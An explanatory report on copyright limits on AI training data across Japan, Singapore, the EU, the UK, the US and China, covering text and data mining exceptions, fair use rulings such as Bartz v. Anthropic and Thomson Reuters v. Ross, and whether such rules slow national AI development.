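# Do legal limits on training data slow national AI development?

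## What are the legal limits on training data, and what would it mean for them to slow a country?

AI developers train their models on very large collections of text, images, code, sound and video. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model can predict or produce similar material. Authors, artists, programmers and publishers hold copyright in much of this material, which lets them restrict who copies it. Countries differ in how much a developer may copy without permission. Japanese and Singaporean law allows a good deal, British law allows much less, and US courts are still deciding how much to allow. Lawyers often discuss the subject as text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large bodies of text, images or data, because such analysis usually requires copying them first.

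Companies and governments often say that a country with strict rules will fall behind in AI. To test that claim, we need to know what the rules forbid, because they can't slow anything else. We also need a measurable definition of falling behind.

### How training copies works

Developers first have to get the data, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how they usually do it. They send out crawlers, programs that visit web pages one after another and save the contents, or they take text that someone else has crawled, often from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. They also download whole databases such as Wikipedia, buy access to private collections, and reuse what their own customers have typed. Some have used pirate libraries. Books3, one of 22 collections in The Pile, a dataset used to train several language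 models, held 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out that the company that trains a model is often not the one that gathered the data.

Raw web data is messy, so developers filter out duplicates and junk, strip menus and buttons from the remaining pages, and merge the results into one dataset. For a language model, they then convert the text into tokens, short sequences of characters that a dictionary maps to numbers. They copy the finished dataset to fast storage near the processors. During training, the machines load it in batches, compare the model's predictions with the real text, and adjust the weights slightly. A single novel may be copied half a dozen times before training starts.

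Copyright covers the copying done to train a model, and the model's output may infringe separately. EU law gives rights holders control over "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form", and Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the EU's highest court, concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that training a language model involves such acts. American law also reserves reproduction to the owner. In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, deleting the dataset afterwards does not help, because the copy has already existed. Copies may fall outside these rules only if they are very brief. One American appeals court found no copy in the legal sense where a buffer held pieces of a broadcast for no more than 1.2 seconds, while another found one where software stayed in a computer's memory long enough for a technician to use it. The batches of data that pass through memory during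 training might or might not count as copies, but the stored dataset does.

A lawsuit that three authors brought against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concerned copies of this kind. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude could give users infringing copies of their books, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Finnegan, another law firm, includes the tokenised versions that Anthropic copied repeatedly during training among the copies at issue. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) considers the training copies separately from the copies, some from pirate sites, that the company used to build a central library.

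Some scholars think this view extends copyright too far. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, and a program that measures patterns in a million novels shows nobody the prose. Sag and Yu (2025), in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, call this non-expressive use and find that countries with very different legal traditions now allow it in some circumstances. Oren Bracha, whose 2024 article Sag and Yu recommend, goes further and argues that such copies do not infringe at all. The Copyright Office and Szpunar both reason instead that training makes copies, so the developer needs a legal basis for making them.

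Whether the finished model is itself a copy is a harder question. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, take up about 4 gigabytes and the images it was trained on take up about 80,000, so the model can contain some of them but not all. Given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it has produced a near-identical version of a portrait in its training data. The U.S. Copyright Office concludes that copying the weights infringes only where the model has memorised a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. If the weights contain no copies, a developer can train a model in one country and bring it into another without copying any protected work there.

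### Permission, and where a developer needs it

A copyright exception allows copying without the rights holder's permission. The EU has one for text and data mining, and Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union in November 2026 that the exception generally covers training language models. The court's press notice on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), adds that it does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

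An opt-out is a rights holder's statement that others may not mine a work, and it stops an exception such as the EU's from applying to that work. The adviser therefore considers news open to training unless its publisher objects, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Website owners can object in their terms of use or in robots.txt, a file that crawlers are supposed to check. Many now do, according to Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*.

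Where no exception applies, the developer needs a licence, which is permission from the rights holder, usually given for money. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of the economic effects of possible reforms, gives the example of Reddit. The discussion site used to let crawlers in freely but began to require authorisation, and has since made large deals with OpenAI and Google.

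Copyright is also territorial, so training falls under the law of the country where the copying and computation happen, which need not be the developer's home country. A government can reach further with a market-access rule, which sets conditions on any model sold in the country, wherever it was trained. The UK government has considered a rule that would require imported models to have complied with British copyright law during their development. The EU's AI Act also claims some reach abroad, though Cooper and colleagues call that claim legally doubtful.

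Privacy law also limits training data. Text and pictures from the web include many identifiable people, and a photographer's permission to use a picture does not settle how a developer may use the face of the person in it. Getty Images, which licenses pictures, told the Copyright Office that the datasets it sells for commercial image models contain only content it has cleared for privacy, publicity and intellectual property rights.

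### The chain behind the slowdown claim

For a legal limit on data to slow a country, all of the following have to hold.

1. The rule binds: it forbids copying that developers would otherwise do.
2. Developers obey it.
3. Obedience costs them data, or money for licences.
4. That loss makes their models worse, later or fewer.
5. They cannot escape by training abroad.
6. The loss falls on the nation, and not only on a particular firm or on everybody in the world alike.

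The claim is weaker if any one of these links fails, and none can safely be assumed. For example, developers may not obey the rule, and one that ignores it loses no data, at least until someone takes it to court. Cooper and colleagues report that the bots that fetch live web data for AI systems increasingly ignore opt-outs. The UK government notes that suing is expensive for small rights holders, who often cannot tell whether anyone has used their work. In one survey of artists, 22% had identified such use and 63% were unsure.

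When a British developer pays a British publisher for training data, the money stays in the country and Britain loses only if the developer's models are worse as a result, whereas a payment from an American developer is a gain for Britain. The UK government counts roughly 14 major licensing deals in 2024 in which the content provider had a British parent company, and all the AI companies involved were American.

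A rule slows a country less if some developers don't obey it or train their models abroad. Suppose it would reduce output by 10% for a developer that obeyed it and trained its models at home. If developers with half the nation's output obey, and half of that output comes from firms that train at home, the nation loses 2.5% of its output (10% × ½ × ½). The rule can still burden particular firms. A large company can rent a data centre overseas, but the UK government suspects that this is harder for small British firms that fine-tune existing models, or adapt them with some further training.

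### Five things that "falling behind" can mean

Much of the disagreement arises because people measure different things. The table separates five outcomes and gives Britain's position on each, according to the UK government's assessment. A notable model here is one that the research group Epoch AI lists as important. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

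| Outcome | What to count | The UK |
|---|---|---|
| Training inside the country | Computation in data centres there | No known frontier training |
| Models by domestic firms | Notable models from developers based there | About 3% in 2020–24, 0% in 2025 |
| Closeness to the frontier | Months between the world's best model and the country's best | No figure |
| Investment | Money going into AI firms and data centres | Third-largest destination in the world |
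| Use by businesses | Share of firms that use AI | 25% in December 2025, up from 16% in January |

Britain nearly fits the case where a rule changes the first of these outcomes but not the last. A developer there usually needs permission to train commercially on protected works, and the government interprets the evidence as suggesting that this effectively prohibits training foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. British firms can still use AI, and more do each year, because they can access foreign models over the internet. In an official survey, about 1% of businesses said that copyright-related legal risk was preventing or delaying their use of AI. That figure may miss some of the effect. Among firms that already mine data, 39% cited legal risks as a barrier to further adoption, though nobody has established how much of this is about copyright.

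A market-access rule, by contrast, applies to a model wherever it was trained, so it gives a developer no reason to move its training. But a developer that finds compliance too expensive can delay or withhold its product, which the UK government names as a risk of the market-access option. That would directly limit the country's use of AI.

These outcomes also differ greatly in size. According to the same assessment, developing frontier models contributed about £2 billion to the British economy in 2024. An estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, implies that the spread of AI through the whole economy could add £55–140 billion in 2030. The government calls that estimate highly uncertain, and the two figures are for different years. Even so, a country could lose more from a modest slowdown in the spread of AI than from losing all of its frontier development.

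### How to tell whether a rule slowed anything

To judge whether a legal limit slowed a country, researchers need to compare what happened with the counterfactual, what would have happened there in the same year without the limit. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so they look for a stand-in, such as a similar country that kept its old law. In an imaginary country, Norland, developers release ten notable models in one year and eight the next, after parliament bans unlicensed training. If a similar neighbour, Sorland, kept its old law and went from 20 models to 22, a rise of 10%, Norland might have released 11 without the ban. The ban's estimated effect would then be a loss of three models, rather than the two suggested by Norland's figures alone. If Sorland had instead gone from 20 to 16, both countries would have fallen by 20%, and the ban would appear to have had no effect.

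Now suppose the price of electricity doubled in Norland alone in the year of the ban. That price is then a confounder, a factor that affects AI development and also varies with the law, so its effect can be mistaken for the law's. Comparing Norland with Sorland no longer isolates the effect of the ban.

Real cases look more like the second version of Norland. The UK's share of notable models was about 11% in 2010–14, before it fell to the levels in the table. The UK government thinks copyright is a likely barrier, but it also names energy costs and the availability of computing power as possible causes. Britain's exception for text and data mining has been in place since 2014, so a change in the rule cannot explain the later fall, although the old rule may restrict developers more now that models need so much more data.

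The counterfactual also depends on what other countries do. The British government compared its options with two scenarios in which it did nothing. In the first, training continues in permissive countries and few developers pay for public web content. In the second, foreign court rulings, policy changes or technical barriers push developers towards licences. A strict British rule would put the country at less of a disadvantage in the second scenario, because its rivals would be paying too.

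"Slow" also needs a unit, which can be months of delay or the percentage of output lost. A rule slows a country by six months if the country reaches in July a level it would otherwise have reached in January. The percentage lost is the gap between counterfactual and actual output, divided by the counterfactual. Norland is missing three of the 11 models it would otherwise have had, a loss of 27%. Delay suits closeness to the frontier, and percentages suit investment or counts of models.

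If output grows at a steady rate, a percentage loss can be converted into a delay. The delay in years is ln(1 / (1 − loss)) divided by ln(1 + growth), where ln is the natural logarithm and both loss and growth are fractions. The UK government expects its AI sector to grow by 10% to 40% a year if the sector follows the path of earlier general-purpose technologies. At 40% growth, a 20% loss amounts to a delay of about eight months. At 10%, the same loss amounts to a delay of 28 months, because slower growth takes longer to make up the loss. A rougher conversion is possible for business use of AI, which rose by nine percentage points in Britain during 2025. A rule that held that use three points lower would have delayed it by about four months.

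The formula assumes a one-off loss, but a rule that lowers the growth rate puts the country further behind every year it stays in force. If annual growth drops from 40% to 30%, after one year the country is 7% below where it would have been without the rule, a delay of under three months. After five years it is 31% below, a delay of about 13 months.

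## What do the statutes of Japan, Singapore, the EU and the UK allow?

All four systems have a copyright exception for text and data mining. Japan passed the first in 2009, followed by Britain in 2014, the EU in 2019 and Singapore in 2021, according to Ueno's *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*. All of these came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so much of the present dispute is about whether older wording fits a newer technology. The exceptions differ in who may use them, for what purpose, and whether a rights holder can refuse.

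### Japan

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets anyone use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary", as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. The article lists data analysis as a permitted purpose and defines it as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing elements of many works. The article took effect on 1 January 2019, according to National Law Review's *Japan's New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024), and replaced the narrower exception of 2009.

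Under the article, someone "enjoys" a work by viewing, reading or hearing it to satisfy an intellectual or mental desire, as AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* explains. A program that calculates which words tend to follow which does not enjoy the text in this sense. Companies may rely on the article as freely as universities. It also covers adapting works and handing them to third parties, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), so one Japanese firm can build a dataset and another can train on it. Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, has called Japan a "paradise for machine learning". He considers its exception more robust than others because rights holders cannot opt out and developers do not need lawful access to the works.

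The exception has limits, which an expert committee under the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body responsible for copyright, tried to define in March 2024. The committee received 24,938 public comments on its draft. Its guidance interprets existing law and does not bind the courts.

In the committee's view, a developer loses the exception if enjoyment of the works is also a purpose of the analysis. Its example is someone who further trains a model on particular works so that it will reproduce all or part of them. Outputs that resemble the training data do not normally prove such an intention, but they may count as evidence if they occur "remarkably" often. Ueno, who sat on the committee, prompted it to add "remarkably" because he feared that developers would otherwise think they had to prevent every frequent overlap. Some scholars reject the committee's approach, arguing that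 all data analysis should qualify because the statute names it as an example of use without enjoyment.

A proviso also withdraws the exception where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". Everyone agrees that this protects a database that its owner has organised for data analysis and is selling. The committee gives the example of a news site that charges for an API, which lets programs fetch its articles in bulk. A developer who avoids the fee by collecting the same body of articles from the site's web pages may fall outside the exception. A developer who bypasses a block on AI crawlers may also fall outside it if the publisher's past conduct suggests that it plans to sell such a database.

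It is unclear how much protection this gives a newspaper. Ueno reads the guidance to mean that a developer infringes only the copyright in the database, and only by copying enough articles to reproduce its creative selection, so the owner of a single article has no claim. But in July 2024 the Agency told rights holders in a checklist that they can legally prevent training on their works by having them sold as part of a training dataset. If the Agency is right, Japanese publishers have something close to an opt-out, although someone must first create such a dataset and offer it for sale.

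The committee also split over style. Suppose a developer trains a model only on one artist's pictures, and users then flood the market with new pictures in the same style. Most members saw no relevant harm, because copyright does not protect style. Others thought that lost demand for the artist's work could trigger the proviso, and the committee recorded this minority view in the main text.

Japanese courts may not settle these points soon. In August 2025 three newspaper companies, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, sued the American AI search company Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court over how its service fetches their articles to answer users' questions. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, can fall under a different provision, Article 47-5, which allows only minor use of a work incidental to a service such as search. The newspapers could therefore win without changing the rule on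 training.

### Singapore

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021, in force since November 2021, lets anyone copy works for "computational data analysis". According to Bird & Bird's *Coming Up in Singapore*, the Act's definition includes using a work as an example to improve a computer program, such as using images to train it to recognise images.

Some people in Singapore doubted that this exception covers generative AI, because parliament passed the Act before the boom and developers copy works partly to generate output. The government rejected both arguments in *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026), by the Ministry of Law and the country's intellectual property office, IPOS. It maintains that the purpose test applies only to the training phase, and that commercial developers qualify because the Act does not exclude them.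 Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) reports that Singapore's courts had not yet tested the exception and that only acts performed in Singapore qualify.

Singapore's section 244, reprinted in LawPlayer's *§ 244 — Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*, sets conditions that Japanese law lacks. The developer must have lawful access to the material and may use the copies only for computational data analysis. It generally may not copy from a source it knows is pirated, or from a flagrantly illegal site if it could reasonably have known the site was illegal. It may give copies to others only to verify results or for collaborative research. A company that crawls the web under section 244 therefore can't sell the resulting dataset to a model developer, whereas a Japanese company generally could.

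Lawful access is the hardest condition to apply. The Act's two examples of unlawful access are getting round a paywall and breaching a database's terms of use. But section 187, which Legal Wires quotes, voids any contract term that "directly or indirectly" excludes or restricts the exception. A clause that forbids AI training therefore has no effect. A clause that allows only personal use and doesn't mention data analysis might be valid. If it is, a commercial developer who ignored it would lose the exception. The government asked for views on such terms in its consultation, which closed in October 2026.

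Singapore's Ministry of Law and IPOS treat a robots.txt file as a voluntary signal that creates no legal duty, so it does not help the publisher. They want to keep it voluntary because technology changes faster than legislation. They do protect paywalls. Technology companies asked for permission to bypass access controls for data analysis, but the government refused because this would undermine lawful access and the licensing of training data, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. A publisher who wants payment from developers therefore has to put the articles behind a paywall, since a notice on an open page has no legal force.

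### The European Union

The EU's copyright directive of April 2019 contains two exceptions, which member states had to write into national law by June 2021. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research. They need lawful access, but rights holders cannot opt out, as Mondaq's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright* explains. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works to which they have lawful access, unless the rights holder has opted out. Developers may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires, a condition that Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, stresses in its response to a call for evidence on EU copyright law.

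The directive defines mining as automated analysis that generates information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. It is disputed whether training a generative model fits this definition. According to Mondaq, a study for the European Parliament found that it fits poorly, but Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) reports that EU courts have consistently treated training as mining. Szpunar agrees with the courts and found that his reading does not violate the three-step test, an international rule that an exception must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with a work's normal exploitation and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder.

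His opinion may nevertheless leave the law on training unchanged. The case, *Like Company v Google*, began when a Hungarian operator of news sites complained about Google's chatbot Gemini. A Budapest court sent four questions, two of them on training, to the EU Court of Justice, whose Grand Chamber heard the parties in March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller (2026), the law firm that represents Google. Szpunar advised the judges to declare the training questions inadmissible. He reasoned that there is no evidence that Google trained on this publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the right at issue covers. He answered the questions only for completeness and describes some of his views on such hypothetical matters as provisional. If the judges follow his advice, their ruling will contain nothing binding on whether Article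 4 covers training.

In the EU, to opt out works that are publicly available online, rights holders must object expressly and by machine-readable means, but what counts as an opt-out is unsettled. Speakers in *A Thousand Times No* (2025), a published discussion of opt-outs, say the meanings of "expressly", "appropriate" and "machine-readable" are all still debated.

In the leading case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that published a free dataset of links to 5.85 billion images with descriptions. In 2021 LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to check that it matched its description, although the agency's terms prohibited automated programs. The Hamburg Regional Court rejected his claim in 2024 because LAION was doing scientific research. It did not decide whether Article 4 would also have applied, but it suggested that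 an opt-out in ordinary language could be valid. An Amsterdam court instead treated the opt-out as a protocol addressed to machines, according to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*. In December 2025 Hamburg's higher court dismissed Kneschke's appeal and held that a clause in ordinary language was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021.

By that reasoning, the same clause might be valid today. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar accepts as opt-outs both robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting website owners use to tell Google not to train on their pages. He thinks terms of use can suffice too, if current crawlers can reliably process them. Language models now read such terms easily. If the Court adopts this test, the EU's exception will shrink as AI improves, even if publishers don't change their terms.

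A developer who respects every opt-out may still infringe copyright if the model memorises works. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in reply to simple requests. In November 2025 a Munich court concluded that the models contained copies of the lyrics. It ruled that the mining exception covers copies made for analysis, but not storing the lyrics in a model. Japan's committee was also concerned with models that reproduce their training data, but it considered the developer's intent rather than the model's contents, which a developer can find harder to control.

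### The United Kingdom

In the UK, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, in force since June 2014, lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The researcher must acknowledge the source where practicable, and needs the owner's permission to pass the copy on or use it for anything else. Rights holders cannot opt out, and any contract term that would prevent the copying is unenforceable.

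Whether the section applies depends on the purpose of the research, not on who does it. A company could rely on it for non-commercial research, but a university could not rely on it to develop a product. The Act doesn't define the boundary between commercial and non-commercial research, which is a problem for a university team that trains a model for a scientific paper and founds a company a year later. Reusing the copied texts for the company would infringe copyright, but the Act doesn't specify whether the company may use the model.

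British law has no equivalent exception for commercial training. Its exception for temporary copies covers only transient or incidental copies that are an essential part of a technical process and have no independent economic significance. A dataset that a developer stores for weeks and reads repeatedly hardly fits that description. The UK left the EU before the deadline for applying the 2019 directive and never adopted Article 4. A commercial developer in Britain therefore needs a licence to train on protected works, even if their owners have never objected.

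### A million news articles

Suppose a start-up copies a million news articles from openly accessible web pages and trains a commercial language model on them, all within one country. The publishers of a third of the articles have opted out in robots.txt. None of the articles comes from a pirate site, and the finished model does not reproduce them.

In Japan the start-up can generally use all one million. It runs a risk if one of the publishers sells a database prepared for data analysis and the start-up has copied enough to reproduce that database's selection, especially if it bypassed a crawler block to do so. In Singapore it can also use all one million, because robots.txt isn't binding there, but it must keep the dataset to itself and check whether any website's terms make its access unlawful. In the EU it can use about 667,000 and must license the other 333,000 or leave them out. In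 Britain it needs permission to use any of them.

These results depend on the details of the example. If no publisher had opted out, the European start-up could copy as many articles as the Japanese one, and if all had, it could copy as few as the British one. Publishers can therefore restrict copying in the EU further without new legislation. A university laboratory doing non-commercial research could copy the whole million in any of the four systems, so a British laboratory could use articles that a European start-up could not. If the articles were behind a paywall, the start-up would have to pay for access in Singapore and the EU before mining them. Japan's Article 30-4 has no such condition, although a Japanese firm that broke through a paywall might violate other laws. The Japanese exception would not cover a developer who fine-tuned a model on one songwriter's lyrics so that it would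 reproduce them.

Japan and Singapore have permissive rules for commercial training on open web pages, while Britain's are restrictive. The EU started close to Japan and moves closer to Britain as more publishers opt out, so a study that gives it the same label for all years will measure its law inaccurately.

| Provision | In force | Who may use it | Main conditions | Main open question | Articles the start-up may copy |
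|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 30-4 | 2019 | Anyone, including for commercial training | No purpose of enjoyment; no unreasonable harm to the owner | Whether selling a training dataset lets publishers stop the copying | 1,000,000 |
| Singapore, section 244 | 2021 | Anyone, including for commercial training | Lawful access; no knowing use of pirated copies; no sale of the dataset | Which contract terms make access unlawful | 1,000,000 |
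| EU, Article 3 | 2021 (deadline for national laws) | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Lawful access; scientific research | How far companies may benefit from the research | 0 |
| EU, Article 4 | 2021 (deadline for national laws) | Anyone, including for commercial training | Lawful access; no opt-out; copies kept only as long as needed | What counts as machine-readable; whether memorised works are covered | About 667,000 |
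| UK, section 29A | 2014 | Anyone, for non-commercial research only | Lawful access; acknowledgement; no transfer of copies | Where non-commercial research ends | 0 |

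## What do courts and regulators in the United States and China allow?

Neither the United States nor China has a copyright exception specifically for text and data mining. American developers rely on fair use, a general defence that judges apply case by case after the copying. China's Copyright Law lists its exceptions one by one and does not mention mining, while its AI regulations require companies to respect intellectual property. Developers in both countries built large models before any court had ruled on whether they were allowed to.

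### Fair use and its four factors

When someone copies a work without permission, section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells the court to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work, since fiction gets more protection than factual writing;
3. how much of the work the copier took;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

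Judges weigh the four fair use factors together, with no fixed formula. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a different purpose or character from the original. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan millions of library books for a search tool, because people search books for a different reason than they read them. The Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2023, when it rejected a fair use defence for licensing an Andy Warhol portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine, because the portrait served much the same purpose as the photograph it was based on. AI companies rely on the Google ruling, while rights holders rely on the Warhol ruling.

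### Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge William Alsup made the first of two California rulings on generative AI in June 2025. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept the pirated and scanned copies in a central library and trained its models on selections from that library.

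Alsup applied the four factors separately to each use. He found training highly transformative because the model learned from the books to write something different. The second factor favoured the authors because their books were expressive. The third favoured Anthropic even though it had copied whole books, because training needed that much text. On the fourth, he compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well produces competing books. He also rejected the argument that Anthropic had deprived authors of licence fees for training, saying the law did not entitle them to that market. He found scanning the purchased books fair as well, because each scan replaced a printed copy that Anthropic had paid for and then destroyed.

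Alsup found that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had taken books it could have bought, and it kept them whether or not it trained on them. He left damages for a trial, but the parties settled for $1.5 billion before it began. The settlement therefore concerns the pirated copies and does not set a price for training.

US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement. Anthropic's settlement covers about 482,000 books, so damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. That is far fewer than seven million books because the pirated collection contained duplicates and the class included only books registered in time with the Copyright Office. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to Associated Press'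 *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement pays about $3,000 per book, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge rejected arguments that the amount was too small. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files but received no licence for future training.

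Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a developer may train on any book it has bought, so the law restricts how developers obtain books much more than how they use them.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same federal district, decided a case that 13 authors had brought against Meta over its Llama models. He also found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he disagreed with Alsup about market harm.

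The authors made two arguments about lost income. They said that Llama could reproduce their books, but their own expert could not get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. They also said that Meta should have paid them for a licence. Chhabria considered the second argument circular, because the authors could demand a fee only if the use was not already fair.

Chhabria was much more interested in a third argument, market dilution, which the authors had barely made. A model trained on novels can help people produce enormous numbers of new ones, and these might reduce sales of the originals without copying a sentence from them. He thought that this argument would often defeat a fair use defence, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. But the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, so Meta won. The ruling covers only those 13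 authors, and others could bring the same claim with better evidence.

Matthew Sag, a law professor, emphasises in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the discussion of dilution was not needed for the result and does not bind other courts. He also objects to the theory itself, because copyright does not protect against competition as such. Readers may prefer a different novel that someone wrote with a model, but they might also prefer one by someone who learned to write from library books. Chhabria thought this comparison ignored scale, since a person who has read a book cannot then produce thousands of competing ones in a week.

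The judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup had treated building a pirated library as a separate use from training. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they were for. A developer that downloads pirated books only to train on them might therefore win before Chhabria and lose before Alsup.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

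The first appellate ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026 and went against the developer, Ross Intelligence. Ross had built a legal search engine that let lawyers type a question in ordinary language and returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright.

Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos to teach the program what a good answer looks like. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers often took their questions from headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The passages labelled great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The district court compared the texts and found that Ross had undeniably copied 2,243 headnotes.

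In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright. It also held that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

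Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains how the court weighed each fair use factor. On the first, Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in training and its customers never saw them. The court focused on the final purpose, which was to help people find relevant law, as Westlaw does, and found the use "minimally transformative, at best". The second factor slightly favoured Ross because headnotes are largely factual. On the third, Ross pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it wrote. The fourth factor went against Ross because it was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross also argued that losing would stall AI development, but it still lost.

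The ruling does not decide whether a company may train a chatbot on books. Montgomery-Reeves writes that "ROSS's AI was not a generative AI", since it only returned existing text. Other courts may still borrow the ruling's reasoning. Madigan wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. In the title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance accuses the court of doing "a disservice to fair use". A chatbot company could answer that a novel and a language model have different purposes, because a novel entertains readers while a language model does many other things. That answer is weaker for a news chatbot that tells people what they would otherwise read in the newspaper.

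| Factor | Bartz, training | Bartz, pirated library | Kadrey, training | Ross, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developer | Rights holder | Developer | Rights holder |
| Nature of the work | Rights holder | Rights holder | Rights holder | Developer, slightly |
| Amount taken | Developer | Rights holder | Developer | Rights holder |
| Market effect | Developer | Rights holder | Developer, for lack of evidence | Rights holder |
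| Result | Fair | Not fair | Fair | Not fair |

### What was pending in December 2026

The largest undecided case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that in September the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to rule on fair use without a trial. In November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. In one, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that OpenAI is wrong to rely on Bartz and Kadrey, and that a working market for training licences already exists. An appeal from Stein's ruling would go to the court that decided the Google scanning case.

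In California, the 13 authors who lost to Meta asked Chhabria in June 2026 for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The Ross appeal also came before its case ended, so the remaining claims can go back to the district court. Plaintiffs continue to file new suits, including eight in November 2026 alone, according to Harfield (2026), *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

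The US government has no single position either. The Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training is fair use and some is not, and it took market dilution seriously. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told Stein that training language models on written works is fair use and that the dilution theory is "deeply flawed". The department warned that paid licensing would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It also argued that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). Stein may ignore the department's view because the government is not a party to the case.

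### Chinese law on paper

Article 24 of China's Copyright Law, in its current form since June 2021, lists twelve situations in which people may use a work without permission or payment. They include private study, quotation, and copying in small quantities for teaching or scientific research. Copying millions of articles to train a commercial model fits none of the twelve. A thirteenth item allows other uses, but only those "provided by laws and administrative regulations", so a judge who follows the text cannot add one for AI training. Even a listed use must not interfere with the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner.

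Chinese courts have sometimes been more flexible than the text of the copyright law. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court advised judges that, where technological innovation requires it, they may consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market, which are essentially the four factors in the American fair use test. However, when the novelist Wang Shen sued Google in Beijing for scanning her book, the courts accepted the display of short extracts in search results but found that copying the whole book infringed her rights.

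The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, add duties for companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Article 7 requires them to use data and foundation models from lawful sources and not to infringe others' intellectual property in training. They also need consent, or another legal basis, to use personal information. The article does not specify when training infringes copyright, so the Copyright Law still governs that question.

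The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. Article 7 is therefore partly a market-access rule. It does not apply to a laboratory that trains a model for internal research or for customers abroad, though copyright law still does.

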